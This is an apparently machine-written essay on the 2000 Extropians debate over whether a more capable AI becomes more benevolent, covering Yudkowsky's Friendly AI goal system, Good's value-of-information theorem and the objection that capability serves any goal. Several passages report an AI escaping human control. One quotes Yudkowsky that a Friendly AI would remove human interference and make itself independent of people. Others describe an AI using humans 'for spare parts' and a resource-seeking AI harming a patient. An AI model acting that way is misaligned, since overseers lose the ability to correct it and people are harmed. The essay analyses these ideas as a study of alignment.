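# Does being more capable make an AI more benevolent? The Extropian debate of 2000 and what has been learned since

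## The exchange of 2000 and the terms it used

In September 2000, members of the Extropians mailing list, an e-mail forum for people interested in radical technology, spent several weeks arguing about whether an artificial intelligence far cleverer than any human would have a reason to treat humans well. The subject line was "Why would AI want to be friendly?" On September 30, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was trying to design such an AI, wrote that an AI that learns becomes better at acting on the world and can therefore become better at being friendly. Two other members replied that a hostile AI would gain from learning in the same way. These brief remarks bear on the general question of how an agent's capability (how well it can bring about the outcomes it aims at) relates to its benevolence (whether it aims at the good of others for its own sake).

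### The list and its members

Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, describes the Extropians as a group of transhumanist futurists centred in California. Transhumanists want technology to carry people past their present biological limits, and most Extropians were also libertarians who saw little or no role for government. The philosopher Max More and a friend started a magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988 with a first edition of 50 copies, and the e-mail list followed in 1991. The archive's index page, *Extropians*, lists 1,633 messages for August 2000, so a thread about the motives of future machines was one of many, alongside discussions of telomerase, gun laws, golden rice and the Burning Man festival.

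Several members became well known. The Effective Altruism Forum post *a double feature on the extropians* names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson alongside Yudkowsky. More, Yudkowsky and two others recently met online to debate AI futures, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026).

The movement had no settled view on whether great power goes with good will. Goertzel quotes More's prediction that the ideal Extropian "will exude benevolence" from an excess of health and self-confidence. He also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought it hardly mattered what people did because they would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel thought this contradiction was the movement's core weakness and also a main source of its energy.

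Yudkowsky signed his messages as a Research Fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was weeks old. A note in Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) dates the institute's creation to July 2000. Eugene Leitl wrote from a University of Munich address and had little patience with Yudkowsky's vocabulary. Zero Powers, presumably a pseudonym, asked the question that began the thread and was still pressing it a month later. Another poster, who signed as Emlyn, prompted Yudkowsky to write the sentence that Leitl and Zero Powers then attacked.

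### Seed AI, supergoals and subgoals

The debate concerned a mind that would grow from what Yudkowsky called a seed AI. Goertzel explains that programmers would first write a fairly simple program of moderate intelligence that could modify its own code, and the program would then make itself smarter and smarter. In an announcement on the Foresight Institute's page *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky defines seed AI as "AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The end product would be a superintelligence, or SI in the posters' shorthand, meaning a mind far more capable than any human in practically every field. The programmers would write only the seed, so they would have to build into it whatever they wanted of the finished mind.

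Above all, they would put a goal there. Yudkowsky divided goals into two kinds. A supergoal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it wants only because it serves a supergoal. Someone who buys a train ticket to visit a sister wants the ticket only for the visit, and no longer needs it if the sister comes to them instead. On 30 September Yudkowsky put the point more strictly. He wrote that subgoals exist only as "regularities in plans", states of the world that are reliably useful for reaching the states the agent really wants, and that they have "no independent desirability". He therefore did not much care whether subgoals form a hierarchy, a network or a set of loops. He thought they should take whatever order best matches how the world works.

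Yudkowsky had drawn a practical consequence from this on 6 September. Jason Joel Thompson had asked whether a superior intelligence would detect and route around anything that limited its effectiveness. Yudkowsky replied that Thompson was confusing the two kinds of goal. Past a certain level of intelligence, he wrote, "you can tell the AI what to do, but not how to do it". He did not state the rest of his reasoning, but it seems to be that a clever agent routes around obstacles, and an obstacle is whatever stands between the agent and its supergoal. The supergoal itself is therefore not an obstacle, so the agent has no motive to get around it.

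Yudkowsky came to regard this distinction as the test of whether anyone was worth arguing with. By 24 September he was complaining that he had talked about it for weeks without effect. A month later he applied it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who had suggested that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop anyone interfering. Yudkowsky dismissed this as "subgoal-stomping-on-a-supergoal", arguing that killing people would only be a means, and that a mind whose supergoal is to be friendly would have no use for such a means. This reply works only if friendliness really is the supergoal and the conjecture is a request that falls under it, because an AI that wanted only to prove the conjecture could still have reason to wipe out humanity.

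Leitl rejected the vocabulary entirely. He wrote that to most AI people a goal is "a reasoning target". A program searches for a path from a starting point, such as a set of axioms, to an end point, such as a statement to prove, and backtracks when it gets stuck. He found this notion rather obsolete too, and preferred to use terms from physics, such as system states and the Hamiltonian (the function that gives a system's total energy and so determines how it moves). A goal in the search sense is just the place where the search stops. It doesn't include the distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it only as a means, which Yudkowsky's argument depends on.

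Yudkowsky used "Friendly", with a capital F, to describe an AI whose goals are benevolent towards humans, not one capable of friendship. When Zero Powers objected on 5 September that friendship and reciprocation are products of human evolution, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would not reciprocate. He wrote that programmers should still avoid an adversarial attitude, because they would then tell the AI the truth and honestly help it to understand. Without that, he argued, they could not build a coherent mind that carries out what they first asked of it.

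### From 5 September to 2 October

Zero Powers opened the discussion on 5 September, in reply to a message from John M. Grigg. It was clear enough why people would want a friendly AI, Zero Powers wrote, "But why would the AI want to be friendly to us?" In a passage that another poster, xgl, quoted the same day, Zero Powers professed no fear of a malignant AI like the one in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but could not see why such a mind would care about "our puny, little problems". Zero Powers thought that humans would be to it roughly what ants are to humans, and that a new intelligence would at best thank its makers and go off to explore.

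The replies came within hours and disagreed. Allsop thought that as a being grew more powerful, it would give lesser creatures more help even if it spent a smaller share of its attention on them, since 0.1 per cent of a billion is more than 1 per cent of ten. xgl understood Yudkowsky to believe that such a mind would act only on what was objectively right, and thought this was grounds for "fear and trembling". Yudkowsky replied that Zero Powers had described how an evolved human would feel in the AI's place. Natural selection made people prone to boredom with inferiors and resentment at being used, he argued, but a designed mind need not have these feelings. He added that if all supergoals are ultimately arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do".

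The same evening, Zero Powers argued that a superintelligence would sit around granting wishes only if it had virtually no curiosity, and that nobody could build one without curiosity, because its makers would have to force-feed it everything it knew. Yudkowsky agreed that it would seek knowledge but denied that this was a problem, because it would do so to grant human wishes better. This is already the argument of 30 September in a plainer form. He added that the AI did not need to enjoy finding things out, since "goals and the ability to model reality are enough".

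Over the next few days the discussion turned to where an AI's friendly goal would come from. Yudkowsky gave his most direct answer on 7 September. Jon Reeves had asked what motive an AI could have for exterminating people, and had suggested that it might come to value diversity as most thinking beings do. Yudkowsky replied that it would need no motive against people in particular, because the danger was that it would see no difference between humans and other matter and would use humans "for spare parts". He added that an arbitrary piece of source code would not start to value diversity by itself. An AI would have a supergoal of being friendly to humans only because "the programming team put it there."

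Zero Powers had already asked how anyone could keep a thinking machine on such a goal once it began to ask existential questions. Yudkowsky answered late on 6 September that if there is no objective morality, such questions have no answers, and the AI has no reason to drop what its programmers suggested. If there is an objective morality, he wrote, "the initial suggestions will get junked anyway". On 9 September Zero Powers asked whether the second case meant that there would ultimately be little assurance of a human-friendly AI. The objection was partly fair. Yudkowsky had conceded the point only on the assumption that an objective morality exists, and such a morality might turn out to favour humans, but he had offered no argument that it would.

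On 24 September, J. R. Molloy gave a different kind of answer, writing that the artificial minds of the future would want to be friendly "because it's the intelligent way to go". He was replying to Yudkowsky's remark about a way of thinking that Yudkowsky had given up. Molloy expected friendliness to come from intelligence, while Yudkowsky expected it to come from programmers.

The last stretch began with a question about definitions from Andrew Lias on 29 September. Yudkowsky answered it briefly, and in the early hours of the 30th Emlyn responded with a short story about a bored and very curious superintelligence that satisfies the letter of the definition while ruining the world. Yudkowsky replied that morning that curiosity is "a perfectly reasonable subgoal of Friendliness" and needs no motive force of its own. Emlyn did not see how curiosity could be a subgoal for a seed AI, and asked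 for more. (The archive stamps this question some forty minutes later than the answer to it, so at least one clock was wrong.)

Yudkowsky's one-sentence answer presents curiosity as a means to the supergoal, Friendliness, in three steps. An agent needs curiosity to think, learn and discover, and it needs to do those things to become more generally efficient at manipulating reality. Yudkowsky concluded that "being more generally efficient at manipulating reality means you can be more efficiently Friendly".

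Leitl replied early on 1 October. He wrote that being more efficient at manipulating reality "also means the exact opposite", and added, "A totally impotent devil is not much of a devil." He and Yudkowsky were also arguing about whether any designed mind could escape Darwinian selection, but his 2 October message on that subject was a reply to an earlier post and is unrelated to the sentence about efficiency.

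On the evening of 2 October, Zero Powers made the same objection as Leitl with a different example, arguing that greater efficiency would let an agent be "more efficiently Unfriendly as well". In Powers's example, someone whose enemy had a photographic memory and learned vastly faster than they did would hope that the enemy was not also very curious or very good at manipulating reality. No direct reply by Yudkowsky to either message turned up in the archive pages consulted.

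### The complaint about the word "Friendly"

Leitl's second and longer complaint in the same message was about the word "Friendly", which he asked Yudkowsky to stop using because it "means different things to different people". He argued that parents who forbid a child something are friendly or unfriendly depending on whom you ask, and that *Das Kapital* and *The Road to Serfdom* are each good to some readers and evil to others. He also brought up the Nazis, who thought they were ridding the world of an evil. Friendliness, he wrote, is not "observer-invariant". If Yudkowsky meant to use a machine to impose his own idea of it on everybody else, Leitl said, he should be open about that and call it "Eliezer-Friendly".

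Other people on the list had the same difficulty. Lamar wrote later that day that she had raised this point with Yudkowsky near the start of the thread and had no response. Molloy had remarked on 30 September that everyone has their own idea of what the word means, and then proposed uploading AI's opponents into a video game, which Molloy said some theorists might find friendly.

This complaint is independent of the one about the devil. Zero Powers objected that power serves both friendly and unfriendly ends, which assumes that everyone can tell the two apart. Even a perfect definition accepted by the whole world would not have answered that objection. Leitl's complaint would stand even if nobody doubted that the AI was sincerely devoted to being Friendly as its builders understood it, because people who disagreed with those builders would still face a powerful mind that meant well by its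 own standards but was, in their view, wrong. A proof that the programmers' goal will survive every self-improvement would therefore not resolve it.

Yudkowsky did have a definition of sorts, which he quoted to Lias on 29 September from a work in progress. Behaviour counts as at least a partial success if it "avoids destruction or modification of any sentient without that sentient's permission" and attempts to fulfil any legitimate request after a check for unintended consequences. Lias had asked what would prevent an AI charged with making humanity happy from rewiring everyone's brain into permanent delirium. The permission clause deals with that and with some of Leitl's cases, because it depends on what the affected person consents to, not on what the agent thinks is kind. The word "legitimate" is weaker. Readers of *Das Kapital* and readers of *The Road to Serfdom* would disagree about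 which requests are legitimate, and the definition gives no way to settle the disagreement.

The definition also covers only Friendly behaviour, which an AI could display out of calculation without caring about anyone. Yudkowsky needed a claim about motive for the rest of his argument, and he made one in his message on the morning of the 30th, where he wrote that the AI "doesn't *want* to disobey the spirit of the rules". Readers could not look up how the definition and the claim about motive fitted together. As late as 24 October, Yudkowsky described the "Friendly AI" section of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, as not yet published.

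### What the disputed sentence claims

The effectiveness claim is that more capability lets an already benevolent agent do more good. For example, as a surgeon who wants her patients to get well becomes more skilled, she can take on operations she once had to refuse and save people who would have died. The reliability claim is that more capability makes a roughly benevolent agent less likely to do harm by mistake. As the surgeon's skill grows, her hand slips less often, so she is less likely to cut the wrong vessel. The two effects usually go together, but they don't have to. A surgeon who moves on from appendixes to hearts may save more lives in total but also make more fatal mistakes.

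A separate claim, the disposition claim, is that more capability makes an agent more likely to have benevolent goals at all. In the surgeon's case, it would mean that years of operating make a person more likely to care about patients. The surgeon's success rate is not evidence for this, because a steady hand would also help a surgeon who wanted to kill a patient.

All three claims appear in the thread. Molloy made the disposition claim explicitly in the line about "the intelligent way to go". Yudkowsky made the reliability claim on the first day, when he said of an AI reprogramming itself that "If it's smart enough, then it won't make mistakes", a hope that Zero Powers called "a very thin line" of what-ifs. The sentence of 30 September contains only the effectiveness claim. "More efficiently Friendly" describes an agent that is already Friendly and gets better at it, and Yudkowsky had set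 that condition the same morning when he called curiosity a subgoal *of Friendliness*. He almost certainly did not mean that learning produces the friendly goal, because he had said three weeks earlier that programmers would put it there.

Taken literally, the objections do not contradict Yudkowsky. A Friendly agent gains from efficiency, and so does an unfriendly one. Both statements seem true and they are compatible, so Leitl was wrong to speak of "the exact opposite". Yudkowsky held the goal fixed at Friendly and increased the capability, while Zero Powers did the same with a hostile goal. The objections count against Yudkowsky only if he was offering efficiency as a reason to expect friendliness, which is the disposition claim, and both critics replied as though he were.

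The subject line asked why an AI would *want* to be friendly, so anything Yudkowsky wrote beneath it looked like an answer to that. Leitl also quoted the efficiency sentence without the preceding line about subgoals of Friendliness, which made the condition much easier to miss. Zero Powers did quote that line and still objected, more likely because of a different worry than out of carelessness. Since 5 September, Zero Powers had been asking whether the friendly goal would be there and whether it would last, and showing that a Friendly AI would be good at its job did not answer either question. Yudkowsky's assurance on that point rested on the programming team. If the team got the goal wrong, the curiosity he had just defended would make the AI better at pursuing the wrong one, and people would be in the position of Zero Powers with the clever enemy.

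## The case that efficiency makes a friendly agent do more good

Yudkowsky's argument, in its strongest form, starts from the assumption that the programming team has succeeded and the seed AI's only supergoal is Friendliness as its builders meant it. The AI then seeks knowledge, computing power and better versions of itself only because it expects them to help it be Friendly, and the more of them it has, the more good it can do. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, but if it is granted, the rest of the reasoning is quite tight, and there is a proof for the case of knowledge.

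### What a Friendly AI would want

What an agent does depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gives the example of two minds that both want a wet sponge. One knows that water makes things wet and puts the sponge in water, while the other believes that fire makes sponges wet and sets it alight. Teaching the second mind about fire and water would correct its behaviour without changing its goal. An agent's good goals therefore give it a reason to learn.

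In the thread of 2000, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to motives that others attributed to future AIs. Leitl had written that the only AI that counted would get through a bottleneck by enhancing itself and would then "radiate", branching into many forms as a phylum does. On 27 September Yudkowsky asked which supergoal would make radiating a good subgoal. He argued that it would not serve friendliness, survival, happiness or any state of the outside world that the AI might want to bring about. He concluded that an AI would do it only if it had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at the expense of its own welfare.

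Curiosity and self-improvement pass this test easily. Yudkowsky acknowledged that power does too. In a related thread that September, someone argued that any intelligent system will rebel when it sees that the people controlling it are blocking its goals. Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He wrote that an AI whose goal was to be friendly to humans would remove human interference with that goal, but would not remove the humans. "Of course" it would invent nanotechnology and make itself independent of them. That independence would let an AI with the right goal help people without interference, but it would also stop people from correcting a goal that was slightly wrong.

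### How desirability passes from one goal to another

Yudkowsky began writing up these ideas the same month as the thread, as a short offshoot of his design document. He announced a first version on 18 April 2001 in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). By then the offshoot was more than twice as long as the rest of the document. Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* followed in June.

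Its basic design is what Yudkowsky calls a causal goal system. If the AI wants A and predicts that B will lead to A, then B becomes desirable too, to a degree that depends on how confident the prediction is. A is the parent goal and B the child goal. B stays desirable only while the AI still wants A and expects B to lead to it. In Yudkowsky's numerical example, achieving A is worth 14.81 more than failing to achieve it, and an event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, so E is worth 12.29. Because E's value comes entirely from A, lowering the value of A to 10.06 automatically lowers the value of E to 8.35.

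An AI can also drop a child goal because it learns that the goal doesn't work. Yudkowsky imagines a simple AI that gives a loud noise a value of 100. Watching a thunderstorm through a camera, it has noticed that flashes of light come before bangs. It is 80 per cent confident that flashes cause bangs, and if they do, it expects a bang after 95 per cent of flashes. Flashing its monitor therefore has an expected payoff of 76, while the act of flashing has a value of minus 1. It flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Its confidence falls to about 17 per cent, which still makes another try worthwhile. After a second silence its confidence is about 1 per cent, flashing is no longer worthwhile, and it stops. The AI doesn't need to feel frustrated to give up, because it only wanted to flash the monitor as a way of making noise.

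An action is not always desirable just because it leads to something that usually serves a goal. Borrowing gives a person cash, and cash usually helps a person get out of debt, but borrowing the cash does not. In Yudkowsky's general version, C may normally lead to B, and B to A, but if C never leads to A, then C gets no desirability from B. Computing power would usually help a Friendly AI to help people, but computing power that it got by dismantling their cities would not, so the AI would have no reason to want it. Yudkowsky says that Friendliness "does not overrule other goals", because a plan that works against Friendliness never becomes attractive.

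Self-improvement gets its value in the same way. A more effective future AI will do more for Friendliness, but only if it is still Friendly. A change that made the AI cleverer but lost the goal would be worthless to it, or worse. Yudkowsky warns programmers against making self-improvement a second supergoal that outranks Friendliness. They may be tempted to do this so that a young AI concentrates on improving itself instead of helping the people nearest to it. But they want that focus because a more powerful Friendly AI would benefit humanity later, and the second supergoal leaves that reason out. The AI would keep improving itself even when this helped nobody, as would an AI that wanted only to solve Minsky's Goldbach problem.

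Yudkowsky also answers the worry that an AI built like this would be too "utilitarian" to be curious. The programmers can tell it that exploring usually fails but leads to useful discoveries in general, so it can explore without expecting a particular discovery each time. Suppose it is 98 per cent confident that exploring leads to a very valuable discovery about once in a thousand tries. It then expects almost every try to fail, so each failure barely lowers its confidence, which drops to 97 per cent only after 416 failures in a row and to 10 per cent only after 6,086. The arithmetic is correct (each failure multiplies the odds by 0.999), so an AI can explore persistently without wanting discovery for its own sake.

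A more serious worry is that a subgoal might persist after the reason for it has gone. People who save all their lives for retirement sometimes can't bring themselves to spend the money. Yudkowsky gives a deliberately trivial example in which a programmer asks the AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. When the programmer then asks at 7:13, the AI says it is six-thirteen, because it has got into the habit of starting with a six. He argues that the AI would itself regard such a habit as a fault, and that it could check the whole path from subgoal to supergoal before any major action. But *Creating Friendly AI* was a design for software that did not yet exist, and both answers describe how a well-built system ought to behave without showing that anyone could build one in which every subgoal lapses when it should.

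### Good's theorem

*Creating Friendly AI* also describes an ideal version of the goal system without subgoals. This version gives every possible state of the world a score for how well it fulfils the supergoals. The desirability of an action is the average score of the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. Decision theorists call the score "utility" and the average "expected utility". In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that chooses this way.

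*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle Good was answering, in the version that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had put forward ten years earlier. Someone considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse can work out its chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. Both probabilities may follow correctly from the evidence behind them, so why should the person prefer the one based on more evidence? Good replied that whoever looks at the extra evidence can expect to choose at least as well as without it.

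To state this exactly, let *a* stand for an act the agent could choose, *h* for a hypothesis about how the world is, and *u(a, h)* for the utility of doing *a* if *h* is true. An agent that chooses straight away picks the act with the highest expected utility and so expects

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_h P(h)\,u(a,h).$$

If it first makes an observation with possible results *e*, it can choose a different act for each result. Before looking, it expects

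$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid e)\,u(a,h).$$

By the theorem, the second quantity is never smaller than the first. To prove it, take the act that the agent would choose without looking and call it *a\**. After any result *e*, the agent can still do *a\**, so the best act given *e* is at least as good as *a\** given *e*. The same is therefore true on average over all the results, and the average value of *a\** is its value before looking, which is the first quantity. Looking gives a strict gain unless a single act would be best whatever the observation showed, in which case the two quantities are equal.

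Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. A government wants to maximise the total net income of everyone in the United States. It can impose the best single tax regime on the whole country, or give each State the regime that works best there. The second policy can't do worse, because the government can still give a State the national regime if that works best there. Each State corresponds to a possible result of the observation, and each tax regime to an act.

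Others reached much the same result before Good. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in January 1930, left an unpublished note that later appeared as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, Torsell's main subject, published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage included a proof in a 1954 book.

### A doctor with and without a test

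Suppose a doctor cares only about how her patient fares. The patient has a 0.6 chance of having condition X. Treatment is worth +10 if the patient has X and −10 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.

Without a test, treating has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Not treating has a value of 0, so she treats. With a perfect test, she treats only when the patient has X, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The test is therefore worth 4. The whole gain comes from the four cases in ten in which she would otherwise have harmed someone who didn't need treatment.

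The example also shows how Ramsey's proof works. If the chance of X is *p*, the doctor can expect the larger of 0 and 20*p* − 10. On a graph, this is a line that stays flat until *p* reaches 0.5 and then climbs. A perfect test moves her estimate of *p* from 0.6 to either 1 or 0, and she can't know beforehand which it will be. On a curve that bends upwards, the average height of the end points, weighted by their probabilities, is never below the height at the starting point, so the test never lowers the result she can expect. Ramsey proved that the curve bends upwards in general.

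Real tests make mistakes. If this one is right 90 per cent of the time for both kinds of patient, her expected value is 5 and the test is worth 3. Out of 100 such patients, she treats 54 of the 60 who have X and 4 of the 40 who don't. The other 6 patients with X go untreated and would have been better off without the test. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about a racing tip, which can mislead the person who listens to it. The theorem guarantees an improvement only in expectation. If the test is right 60 per cent of the time or less, a negative result gives her no good reason to withhold treatment, so she may as well treat everyone, and the test is worth nothing.

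In this case the test also cuts the number of patients she harms by treating them from 40 to 4, so the effectiveness claim and the reliability claim are both true. If the chance of X changes to 0.4, only the effectiveness claim is true. Treating without a test then has an expected value of −2, so she treats nobody and harms nobody. With the 90 per cent test, she treats 36 of the 40 patients who have X and 6 of the 60 who don't. Her expected value per patient rises from 0 to 3, but the number of patients she harms rises from none to 6. Like the surgeon who moves on to hearts, she does more good in total but makes more harmful mistakes.

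Good's theorem is about information, but capability also includes skills and resources, for which the argument is simpler. An agent that gains a new option can still take any of its old ones, so the best available option can't get worse. If the doctor has no test but gets a gentler drug, worth +8 to patients with X and −2 to the rest, her expected value at the original odds rises from 2 to 4.

### What the theorem assumes

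"Free" here means taking no time and giving up no opportunities, as well as costing no money. An AI that studied medicine for a century before treating anyone would not be following Good's advice. Yudkowsky's design also requires self-improvement to produce enough later Friendliness to justify the effort, and the AI keeps track of how it is treating people in the meantime.

The agent must also update its beliefs correctly, by moving to the probabilities that it already assigned conditional on what it has learned. It must then choose the act with the highest expected utility, and it must know beforehand that it will do both. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to agents that learn things with only some degree of confidence. The result may fail, however, if an agent can learn something without knowing exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow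 describe an unmarked clock whose hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, and a viewer who can read it only to within one position either way. If the hand points to 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the number is even looks attractive, but it loses because 53 is odd. Wherever the hand is, looking makes the viewer favor the wrong answer, so a viewer who understands the set-up should refuse to look. Ahmed and Salow admit that their account of what the viewer learns is open to dispute, and the case is very unlike most of the learning that a doctor or an AI would do.

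The proof also assumes that the goal stays fixed, since the same function *u* appears in both formulas. It does not apply if learning changes what the agent wants. If reading test results gradually made the doctor indifferent to her patients, more tests could easily leave them worse off. This is a practical concern for an AI that rewrites itself. *Novamente goal system*, a 2002 message on the SL4 mailing list, suggests that such an AI's notion of Friendliness might drift a little with each round of modification.

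Finally, looking must not change the situation the agent is choosing in. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography until a free plot summary reveals the villain. It also includes a case where someone else responds to the agent's curiosity. You must choose between a black box and a white one, but may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected you not to, and you think the two equally likely. If you judge acts purely by what they cause, then without looking you take the white box and can expect $1. If you do look, you become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which from your starting point is worth only 50 cents. The predictor is artificial, but people do react to being watched.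 Patients who learn that a doctor is collecting information about them may stop telling her the truth, and a powerful AI that openly gathered knowledge and resources could expect stronger reactions. In such cases, more capability could leave even a benevolent agent able to do less good.

### The one goal at the top

A few hours after Leitl's reply on 1 October 2000, another message in the thread, with no author shown in the archive, took the subgoal argument further. It describes subgoals as "fundamentally heuristics", which people use because they are not clever enough to work directly from their real goals. A mind with unlimited computing power would not need them. It would judge each possible change only by whether the world afterward ranked higher under its top-level goal than the world before. A real AI might need subgoals or might use some other method, but ideally it would act as though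 it had considered every possible action and picked the best.

Yudkowsky took the same view in 2001, when he described subgoals as stored intermediate steps that enough computing power could always eliminate. He pointed out that even the chess program Deep Blue judged positions partly by counting pieces, although pieces matter only because they help a player win.

The unsigned message drew two conclusions about the top-level goal. One was that an AI can have only one, since several would build contradictions into it. Emlyn had argued for several conflicting goals and doubted that one would be enough, to which Yudkowsky had replied, "Why on Earth not?" The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the message allows a single goal to have parts, such as maximising A as long as B does not fall below some minimum, and the formula in *Creating Friendly AI* adds up several supergoals with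 different weights. Either method produces one overall ranking of outcomes. An agent has a problem only if it has two rankings and no rule for settling conflicts between them.

The other conclusion gives more reason to doubt the result. The message says that "make people happy" is "far too vague" to serve as a top-level goal, because the AI needs an algorithm that scores how desirable any possible state of the world is. If means have no value of their own, everything the AI does depends on those scores, and sensible subgoals can't make up for a mistake in them. An AI that gave its highest score to the permanent delirium that Lias feared would pursue medical knowledge as a subgoal, and the more it learned, the sooner it would bring that delirium about.

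Knowledge settles some disputes about what a Friendly AI should do. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two political parties fight over whether cars should drive on the left or the right. Both parties ultimately want fewer accidents, so an AI that controls the traffic can find out which side is safer and satisfy them both. He admits he can't think of any interesting real issue that people argue about entirely in those terms. If one party cared about accidents and the other about a sacred tradition of driving on the left, the AI could not work out from accident figures how much weight to give each.

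Good's theorem has the same limit, because it takes the function *u* as given. It shows that an agent can expect to do better by *u* when it knows more. If *u* measures the good of others, and the other assumptions hold, greater efficiency lets the agent do more good. Yudkowsky was right about this effectiveness claim. But the doctor's test is worth 4 to her patient only because she wants the patient to get well. By Leitl's reasoning, it would be just as useful to a malicious doctor.

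## The objection that capability serves any goal

Leitl and Zero Powers each stated their objection in a sentence or two, without working it out. The example of the doctor's test can be used to do so. The patient again has a 0.6 chance of having condition X, and the treatment is again worth +10 to a patient with X and −10 to a patient without it. This time the doctor wants the patient harmed, so to her the treatment is worth −10 if the patient has X and +10 if not.

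Without a test, the expected value to her of treating a patient is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, because the treatment would help more often than it hurt. Doing nothing is worth 0, so she does nothing. With a perfect test, she treats only patients who don't have X, and her expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. The test is therefore worth 4 to her, the same as it was worth to the doctor who wanted the patient to get well.

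The match doesn't depend on these numbers. Let *D* be the expected benefit to the patient of treating, once the doctor has seen the test result, and let *d* be its average over all the results, which is also the expected benefit before she looks. The test is worth

$$E[\max(0,D)]-\max(0,d)$$

to the kind doctor and

$$E[\max(0,-D)]-\max(0,-d)$$

to the hostile one. For any number *x*, max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) = *x*, so the difference between the two values is E[*D*] − *d*, which is zero. Any test, good or bad, is worth the same to both doctors as long as they have only two acts to choose between. The test that is right 90 per cent of the time was worth 3 to the kind doctor, and it is worth 3 to the hostile one. Out of 100 patients she treats 36 of the 40 who don't have X, and also 6 of the 60 who do, whom she helps by mistake. A better test would spare her those mistakes, so the reliability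 claim has a mirror image: more capability makes a hostile agent less likely to do good by accident.

With more than two acts, a test can be worth more to one doctor than to the other. Suppose both doctors also have a poison worth −10 to every patient. The kind doctor never uses it, and a perfect test is still worth 4 to her. The hostile doctor gives it to everyone and expects 10, so the test is worth nothing to that doctor. Harm often takes less knowledge than help does, so some kinds of learning may be worth more to a benevolent agent. The hostile doctor's patients are still worse off than they were without the poison. The objection holds even when the test's value differs between agents, because it relies only on Good's result that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, which applies to hostile and kind agents alike.

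### An agent that only wants the drug

An agent can do harm without being hostile. Yudkowsky himself made this point in September 2000, when he warned that an AI might use people "for spare parts" without having anything against them.

Suppose the hospital has one dose of the drug, and an AI elsewhere in the building wants it to make a solvent. The AI gives no weight to what happens to the patient. The solvent works only if the dose is pure. The dose has a 0.4 chance of being pure, and its purity makes no difference to patients. Using a pure dose is worth +10 to the AI. Using an impure one would ruin its equipment and is worth −10.

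If the AI can't measure purity, it expects −2 from taking the dose, so it leaves the dose alone. The patient, treated by the kind doctor with her perfect test, can expect 6. If the AI then learns to measure purity, it takes the dose four times in ten and expects 4, and the patient's expectation falls to 3.6. The AI's attitude to the patient is the same in both cases, and it was harmless in the first only because it didn't know enough to get what it wanted. A test for condition X would be useless to the AI, since the result would never change what it did.

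### Plato, Aristotle and Kant

The argument that capability serves any goal is much older than AI. In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (366c–367d, translated by Harold North Fowler in 1926), Socrates questions Hippias, a travelling teacher who is proud of his arithmetic. Hippias agrees that he could say what three times seven hundred is faster and better than anyone. Socrates then asks who could most dependably give a wrong answer. An ignorant man who wanted to lie might tell the truth by accident, but Hippias could lie "always and uniformly". Socrates concludes that the person best able to tell the truth about numbers is also best able to lie about them.

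Socrates goes on to other skills. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can't run faster, and in medicine the mind that harms patients' bodies on purpose is "the more scientific" (375b). Hippias accepts all this. Then Socrates asks whether justice is a power, a kind of knowledge, or both (375d). If it is any of these, the more capable soul is more just. But the more capable soul is the one that can do wrong on purpose, so whoever does wrong on purpose must be the good man (376b). Hippias refuses to agree, and Socrates replies that he can't agree with himself either.

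Socrates never says where the argument went wrong, but the mistake is most likely the premise that justice is a skill like arithmetic. Knowing arithmetic lets Hippias tell the truth or lie, and what he wants determines which he does. If justice consists partly in wanting the right things, then becoming more powerful doesn't by itself make a soul more just. Socrates also leaves another way to avoid the conclusion by adding "if there be such a man", since perhaps nobody who really knew what was good would do wrong on purpose.

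Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from the goodness of the goal it serves, a distinction the dialogue lacks. In book VI, chapter 12 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes cleverness as the ability to do whatever leads to a goal we have set ourselves, and to reach it (1144a23–28). If the goal is noble, the cleverness deserves praise. If the goal is bad, the cleverness is "mere smartness" in W. D. Ross's translation, or "ruthless" in the online text *Book 6*. Three chapters earlier, Aristotle says that a clever bad man can deliberate correctly, in the sense that he gets what he set out to get, even though it is "a great evil" (1142b18–20). Zero Powers's efficient enemy is clever in this sense.

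But Aristotle didn't think that all practical intelligence was neutral. He ranked practical wisdom above cleverness. Practical wisdom includes cleverness but also requires a grasp of which ends are worth pursuing. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best, and this premise "is not evident except to the good man", because wickedness distorts how people see it. He concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good (1144a29–b1), which implies that a villain's mind is defective even when his schemes succeed.

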